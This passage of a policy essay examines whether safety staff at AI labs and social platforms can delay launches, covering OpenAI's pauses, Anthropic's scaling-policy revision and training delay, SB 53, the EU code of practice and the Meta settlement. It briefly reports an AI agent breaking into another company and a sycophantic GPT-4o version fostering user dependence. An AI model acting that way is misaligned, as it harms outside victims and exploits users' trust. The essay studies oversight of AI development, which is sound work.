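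These powers cover dangerous actions during training and internal use, and would not let anyone stop a release because of doubts about users' welfare. OpenAI also had its own strong interest in preventing another break-in. When an AI agent attacks another company, the victim, regulators and investors all know about it, whereas a user who slowly becomes dependent on a chatbot may never complain. The August pauses are good evidence that OpenAI will slow down to contain a danger that threatens the company as well as the public, but much weaker evidence of what it would do about a model that harms some users while increasing daily use.

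### Anthropic drops a promise, then delays anyway

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once contained a firmer promise than OpenAI's framework. From 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models beyond certain levels of capability until it had adequate safeguards, which meant stopping if the safeguards were late. A new version in February 2026 removed that unconditional promise and separated the measures Anthropic would take by itself from those it thought the whole industry should take.

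Anthropic gave several reasons for dropping its old promise. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and a single company could not achieve the strongest protections, such as security against theft by a hostile state. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models. Anthropic promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards. According to TIME, it would still delay development if its leaders thought both that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

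The argument about competitors is serious, because a pause by one lab may only change which company builds a dangerous model first. But the revision also means that Anthropic's safety staff can no longer point to a missing safeguard and say that training has to wait. They now have to persuade the leaders that the company is far enough ahead to delay training. Competition becomes a reason to go on, much as rivalry with TikTok reportedly did at Meta.

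Nine months later, Anthropic delayed training anyway. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had concluded in September that AI was advancing too fast for work on its risks to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced the steps listed in the table. According to the passage on the delay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic "recently decided" to require better alignment and security than it had, and no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision.

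Anthropic's leaders set a higher standard and then waited to meet it. This reflects well on their intentions and shows that a company can delay without a binding promise. But because no promise bound them, the same leaders could have decided otherwise. A safety employee who wants the next delay can cite this example but no rule that requires one.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up about half its lead. Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and its shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. This suggests that a public company can announce a safety delay without its share price falling, at least when it is doing well. It doesn't show that the delay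 cost Anthropic nothing, since investors may have expected customers and governments to reward caution.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. The company had also begun to give outside evaluators access similar to employees'. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, pointed out that it was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. That could matter more than the six-week delay itself, because a delay is only useful if somebody does the safety work in the meantime.

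### How much time do the delays buy?

The training delay probably makes very little difference. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models how AI might develop, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Six weeks of lost pretraining can have such a small effect because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime and other labs do not stop. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but thought that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, probably under an agreement with China.

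The 14-day wait might do more. AI models now carry out a growing share of AI research, so a lab that uses each new model immediately can build the next one faster. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put waiting periods into the AI Futures Project's model of this process:

| Wait before using each new model for research | Delay to superintelligence |
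|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days |
| 60 days | 126 days |

The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies to every new generation of models. It is still small because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but even a 60-day wait adds only about a third of a year. These figures come from one model of a process that has never happened, so their ratio is more useful than the exact number of days.

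The estimates concern the whole field's progress toward dangerous AI, so delaying a particular model can still be worthwhile. Six weeks could be enough to secure the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. A lab that practices stopping may also find it easier to stop next time.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to leaving such choices to the companies at all. He agrees with Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it down. A leading company gives up less by slowing everyone than by slowing itself. Amodei has since done both, which partly answers the charge of self-interest but not Karpf's main point, that one executive's judgment is a poor substitute for a rule.

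According to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted access to OpenAI's. He mentions this only in passing in his newsletter, which is weak evidence for such a large intervention. If he is right, the government's action was the only halt that year that did not depend on what a lab's leaders wanted.

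## What would make safety authority hold?

Safety staff are most likely to keep their authority if a company sets limits before it sees test results, lets someone outside the product teams delay a launch, and makes it hard for the chief executive to undo either arrangement. These arrangements would not have reversed all the platform decisions, because many of those decisions rejected a new safeguard, and the power to stop a launch can't force a company to adopt one. The laws and agreements now in force mostly require companies to write rules, follow them and give reasons, but they leave the final decision with the same executives.

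### Where the comparison with platforms breaks down

AI labs share several of the conditions that made growth metrics powerful at Facebook. OpenAI tracks how often people return to ChatGPT, much as Facebook tracked sessions, and its A/B tests detect a change in return visits far more easily than a rare harm. Competitors push both AI labs and social media companies to launch quickly, and the chief executive usually makes the final decision.

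Some of the differences between labs and platforms favor the labs. Labs test models for dangerous abilities before release and publish thresholds for those abilities, so a safety employee can point to a written rule. They also have a stronger legal reason to be careful. Carozza and Nossel (2025) note in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations* that US law generally shields platforms from liability for what users post, and that legal experts largely agree chatbots will get no similar protection.

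Labs sell to businesses as well as to the public. A firm that pays for a model to check contracts wants correct answers and has little use for flattery. But *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025), which draws on experience in TikTok's safety teams, points out that one company often develops a model and another builds the product. Safety staff at the lab may never see what the customer launches.

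Some of a lab's mistakes are also harder to correct than a platform's. Facebook could restore its emergency settings within days of the Capitol riot. A lab can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, it can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so safety staff can't reverse the release.

The worst risks also have no past cases to count. Facebook could compare how many users in two groups received threats, but nobody can do this for a pandemic that a chatbot helped cause. Labs have to test whether a model could help cause one, then argue about how likely the harm is. The platform cases are therefore a better guide to how a lab will treat flattery or dependence than to how it will treat a model that could help build a weapon.

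### What existing rules require

Three sets of rules cover parts of this problem. Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to have an independent compliance function that monitors whether the company obeys the law (article text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*).

California's SB 53 covers developers of the most advanced AI models, but its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after the legislature passed a stricter bill that was vetoed, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law took effect on January 1, 2026. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

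The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code for the most advanced models. The Commission's powers to enforce the act, including by recalling a model, began on August 2, 2026, according to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

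| Arrangement | Article 41 | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits set in advance | None | The company writes its own and must follow them | The company writes its own and adds a safety margin |
| Veto for safety staff | None, but they can warn directors | None | None |
| Burden of proof on the launch | None | Summary of the risk assessment, due by launch | Detailed justification, normally due by launch |
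| Emergency measures that stay on | None | None | Removing a safeguard may require a new assessment |
| Access to the board | Direct reporting line | Directors see internal complaints each quarter | A board committee should oversee risk |
| Protection for dissent | Limits on removing the head of compliance | Strongest for staff who handle the gravest risks | Non-retaliation, as an example of good practice |
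| Outside checks | Compliance staff supervise a separate audit | No audit required | Outside testing, with exceptions |

### Limits set before the results

Under the EU code, a company must define measurable levels of risk for each listed danger, based mainly on what a model can do. It may proceed only if it finds the risk acceptable after adding a safety margin. Suppose a company accepts models that solve up to 20% of a set of dangerous tasks. Its new model solves 16%, but testers think a skilled attacker could raise that by 6 percentage points. Adding that margin brings the score to 22%, so the company may not proceed.

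The limit has to be set before the test because people can usually find a reassuring number afterward. Suppose a launch has no real effect on five unrelated measures of well-being, and each has a 5% chance of looking better by luck. A manager who chooses the measure after the test has a 23% chance of finding an improvement to cite.

A limit on acceptable losses, set in advance, would have replaced Mark Zuckerberg's vague condition for removing downstream MSI with a figure, but it would have changed the outcome only if he had been willing to accept some loss. The outcome for teenagers' private accounts would also have depended on the limit. The growth team predicted that private accounts would reduce daily teenage use by 2.2%, so an agreed limit of 3% would have allowed the change and a limit of 1% would have stopped it. Executives may find it easier to accept a loss in principle than after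 a growth team has told them its size.

A company can get around its safety limits by setting them loosely or by changing them later. SB 53 makes a developer follow its own published framework, but the developer writes the thresholds and may revise them. The developer has 30 days to publish a revision and its reasons, so in principle it could relax a limit, release a model and explain the change afterward. A better rule would delay any looser limit until the next model. Companies also need a yearly limit on top of the one for each launch, because small losses of safety can add up even when no single launch breaks the rule.

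### A veto, and what it can't do

None of the three sets of rules gives safety staff a veto. Under Article 41, the head of compliance may "raise concerns and warn" the company's management body, which remains responsible for the decision. The EU code recommends that at least one executive monitor risk without also running research or product development. This separates that executive from the launch targets but doesn't give them the power to stop a launch.

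The power to veto launches would not have helped the five departments that could only advise in the dispute over private accounts. They wanted to launch a change that made teenagers' accounts private, and a veto could only have blocked launches, so the accounts would have stayed public. A veto would not have saved Sparing Sharing or the removal of downstream MSI either, because both were changes to a product already in use.

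A veto would have helped when the company wanted to launch something risky or remove a safeguard. With one, safety staff could have blocked the return of cosmetic-surgery filters to Instagram in 2020, or kept Facebook's cap on group invitations in place that December. In the other cases, they would have needed the power to require a safeguard, which OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has on paper. Approvals could also expire, so that an old setting, such as public accounts for teenagers, would have to pass the same review as a new one.

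The people who control careers, or who define which changes need a vote, can weaken a veto without abolishing it. Samidh Chakrabarti's superior made "zero drama" a condition of a good performance review, which would discourage most people from using a veto often. Article 41 offers some protection by requiring the management body to approve the removal of the head of compliance. That protection does not cover the officers below, who probably do most of the arguing with product teams. A company can also call a change minor so that it never reaches the vote.

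### Making the launch prove itself

The EU code puts part of the burden of proof on the company. Before a launch, the company must explain in writing and in detail why the risks are acceptable, under what conditions that reasoning would fail, and how it made the decision. If a later change to the model seriously undermines that reasoning, the company must finish a new assessment before releasing the change. The report must include at least five random samples from each relevant test, so that regulators don't have to rely on the company's summary.

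Facebook's friending team apparently didn't have to check for spam and harassment when it built tools that encouraged heavy senders of friend requests to send even more. Such a requirement would probably have stopped the tools or at least limited who received them.

But it is hard to prove that something is harmless. Suppose a serious harm affects 1 in 10,000 users and a new feature has no effect on it. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase in the harm, a company would need about four million users in each group of an A/B test. With one million in each, the test would usually fail to rule out that increase, even though the feature was safe. Requiring this proof therefore makes sense for a few large decisions, such as a new engagement metric, the default settings for children or a new AI model, but not for minor interface changes.

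Without past cases, the proof has to be an argument based on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. The company writes this argument itself, so a poor one may get through unless an outsider reads it critically. The code also has weaker requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company must check benchmark scores and confirm that it knows of no important difference in behavior, but it may know of none only because it hasn't tested for one. The code also lets a company acting in good faith delay the full report to the regulator by up to 15 business days if it supplies a shorter version immediately.

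### Keeping emergency measures on

In December 2020, Facebook's emergency measures ended unless someone made a case for keeping them. The opposite rule would require a named person to explain in writing why each measure was safe to remove, ideally after testing the removal on a random group of users. OpenAI did something similar in 2026 when it restarted its riskiest research runs one by one after checking each.

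Under this rule, a Facebook employee could easily have justified ending automatic removal at low confidence. Ending the invitation cap would have been harder to justify, so the cap would probably still have been in force on January 6. That might not have prevented the riot, since Stop the Steal first grew huge with the cap in place.

The rule also gives executives a reason to refuse emergency measures. Zuckerberg accepted the full demotion of likely incitement only for emergencies, and he might have refused it if he had expected to be stuck with it. A milder version would keep each measure for a fixed period and require written reasons for ending it sooner. A 90-day period for Facebook's invitation cap, starting in mid-October, would have run until mid-January.

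A company could still neglect a measure without officially ending it, as Facebook did when it kept recommending political groups after promising to stop. So someone has to check that each measure is working.

### A direct line to the board

Article 41 addresses the problem of bad news not reaching a company's leaders. The head of compliance must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body. That body must approve the company's approach to risk at least once a year and spend enough time on it.

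This arrangement would have helped Chakrabarti, whose complaints about Guy Rosen went to human resources after Rosen had broken up Chakrabarti's team. It would have done little for the staff who took ranking changes to Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg already knew about the dispute over downstream MSI, and he controlled most of the shareholder votes, so directors who disagreed with him had little power to overrule him. A reporting line is useful if the people at the top don't know about a problem, or if they can overrule the person who caused it.

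OpenAI has directors who can overrule the chief executive, but they depend on the company for information. If testers could take concerns directly to the Safety and Security Committee, those concerns would reach people with the power to act on them.

A company can satisfy the formal requirement and still leave the safety team without the means to investigate anything. Jan Leike complained that OpenAI's superalignment team had struggled to get computing power. Under the EU code, management should provide "appropriate" amounts of resources, including computing power, money, staff and access to information, but there is plenty of room to argue about what is appropriate.

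### Protection for people who object

SB 53 gives some employees a safer way to report a danger. A large developer must let them report anonymously, update them every month on its investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. A director accused in a report doesn't receive it. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way without the report.

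These protections are strong but cover only the small group of employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, an employee must have reason to believe that the company has broken this law or is creating a specific danger of catastrophe. A catastrophe means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments removed contractors from the new protections, according to a California Legislature analysis.

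Most of the platform disputes would have fallen outside this definition, as would a tester's concern about a flattering chatbot. The quarterly report can also reach directors weeks after a model's release, too late to stop the launch. A channel like this might have given Frances Haugen an alternative to copying documents, but only if the law had covered harm that builds up across many users. In a small team, managers may guess who made an anonymous complaint.

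The EU code covers a wider range of risks but has weaker wording. It lists non-retaliation among examples of a "healthy risk culture". The independent experts who led the drafting acknowledged remaining gaps in European whistleblower protection and asked the EU's AI Office to create a dedicated channel.

SB 53 could also lose its force, because its own terms let federal law override it. In 2025, President Trump ordered an effort to replace state AI laws with a national approach, though Carozza and Nossel thought Congress was unlikely to act soon.

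### An auditor with access but little power

Meta's August 2026 settlement with the states includes the strongest outside check on a platform so far. Meta and a bipartisan committee of up to six state attorney general offices must agree on an independent auditor. According to Bansal and Hendrix, the auditor can interview staff, inspect systems and read raw data and internal messages. Meta must produce a plan to correct any serious weakness the auditor finds, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding.

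Swift (2026), in *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal*, reports that Meta whistleblowers and others considered the auditor a key part of the agreement, though nobody thought the provision was perfect. New Mexico had won its own court order against Meta earlier that month, but without a comparable way to enforce it.

An auditor with this access could have found out how few people used Instagram's "Take a Break" reminders, and might have noticed that Facebook was still recommending political groups. In both cases, the auditor could have checked the company's public statement against its data. An auditor would have had much less influence on the decision to keep teenagers' accounts public, because Meta was free to make it. Private accounts are now a term of the settlement, so the auditor can check whether Meta complies.

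Secrecy is the main weakness. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents are unlikely to see the data. A company may also be able to keep its riskiest discussions from an auditor by sending them through its lawyers. According to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*, the judge who approved the deal raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice.

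The EU code is better on publication. It requires testing by outsiders who don't depend financially on the company, and suggests that at least 20 business days is enough for most tests. It also provides for independent researchers to study models after release, and the company can't normally delay their findings for more than 30 business days. But a company may launch without outside testing if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough and failed to appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

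Outside advisers have less power than auditors. Carozza and Nossel point out that OpenAI called its mental health council "non-binding" and that all its members except one Briton were based in North America, although OpenAI's products are available in more than 150 countries. They argue that advisers need money, data, safeguards for their independence and a company willing to accept commercial losses. Both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, so they have an interest in the idea, but their conditions are sensible.

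### GPT-4o under two of these rules

The April 2025 launch of HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, shows how much a rule's effect depends on its details. OpenAI had safety tests that could block a launch. It also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress, and it did not yet use its research on emotional reliance in launch decisions. The table shows how different versions of a fixed limit and a veto would have applied to HH.

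| Rule | Version of the rule | Result for HH |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Covers only the blocking tests OpenAI had at the time | Passes, because none measured sycophancy |
| Fixed limit | Sycophancy may be at most 10% worse than in the previous version | Stopped if the increase was larger than that |
| Fixed limit | Sycophancy score must stay below 0.10 | Very probably stopped |
| Veto | Staff must point to a failed test | Passes |
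| Veto | Staff may delay a launch on their own judgment | Stopped if the Model Behavior team used its power |

The 10% rule allows small increases to add up across updates. If each of GPT-4o's five major updates had been 10% more sycophantic than the version before it, the fifth would have been 61% more sycophantic than the original without breaking the rule. An absolute limit would cap the total. Even the later version of GPT-4o that scored 0.145 would have exceeded a limit of 0.10.

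The veto would have helped only if the team had been confident enough to use it. The unease that Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe would have been a weak reason to reject the model outright, but it might have justified a delay of a week or two to design a test. OpenAI would then have had a number from that test to debate before the launch.

Neither rule would have protected people from GG, the version already in use, which was also too flattering. The limit would have to apply to live models as well as new ones.

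SB 53 and the EU code both came too late for HH, and they might not stop a similar model today. Under SB 53, harm spread over many private conversations would not count as a single catastrophic incident. The EU code names four risks that companies must always assess: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Flattery fits poorly under harmful manipulation, which the code defines as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior. Companies must also consider other risks, including those to public mental health, but only if they come from a model's most advanced capabilities, and OpenAI could argue that the risks from flattery don't.

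### Would this give safety staff too much power?

Most of these arrangements would delay some harmless launches, including some that would have helped people. Blocking GPT-5 for a month, for example, would have left users with GPT-4o, which was worse at recognizing mental health problems. So a company should let staff quickly restore an older version or add a safeguard, and save the slow review for changes that might increase risk.

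Delays also matter less if rivals face them too. Meta says the settlement's protections for teenagers will be "truly effective" only if TikTok and YouTube adopt them. SB 53 applies the same duties to every large developer, but because each writes its own thresholds, a careful company may still wait longer than a careless one.

Safety staff will also make mistakes. Suppose a company plans 100 launches, of which 5 would cause serious harm. Its testers object to 4 of the harmful launches and to 10% of the others. They would then delay about 14 launches, roughly 10 of them unnecessarily. Those unnecessary objections may be acceptable in exchange for stopping four harmful launches if each delays a launch by two weeks, but probably not if each cancels the product. A veto should therefore expire after a short time unless a test or a more senior body confirms the concern.

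The fear of unchecked power is reasonable too. Facebook's Public Policy department already had something close to a veto and used it to block safety measures that might upset powerful politicians. Safety staff could also let their politics influence what they call harmful. A company can reduce this danger by limiting the veto to harms it has named in advance, requiring written reasons, and letting product teams appeal to the directors. Treating limits on friend requests differently from decisions to remove what people say would also help.

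Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Vykhrest contrasts companies that ask how little they can do to avoid liability with those that ask how much harm they can prevent. SB 53 may encourage the first approach. Its maximum penalty, cut from $10 million during drafting, is $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to it. Companies also have a reason to promise less, because they can be fined for breaking their own frameworks. Anthropic dropped its firmest promise nearly two months after the law took effect, although it gave other reasons.

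Auditors could check whether a safety review is a formality by counting how many launches it stopped or changed each year. A count of zero might mean that it is, or that product teams fix problems before the review. To tell the difference, auditors would have to read early drafts, including proposals that safety staff weakened or abandoned because they expected to lose.
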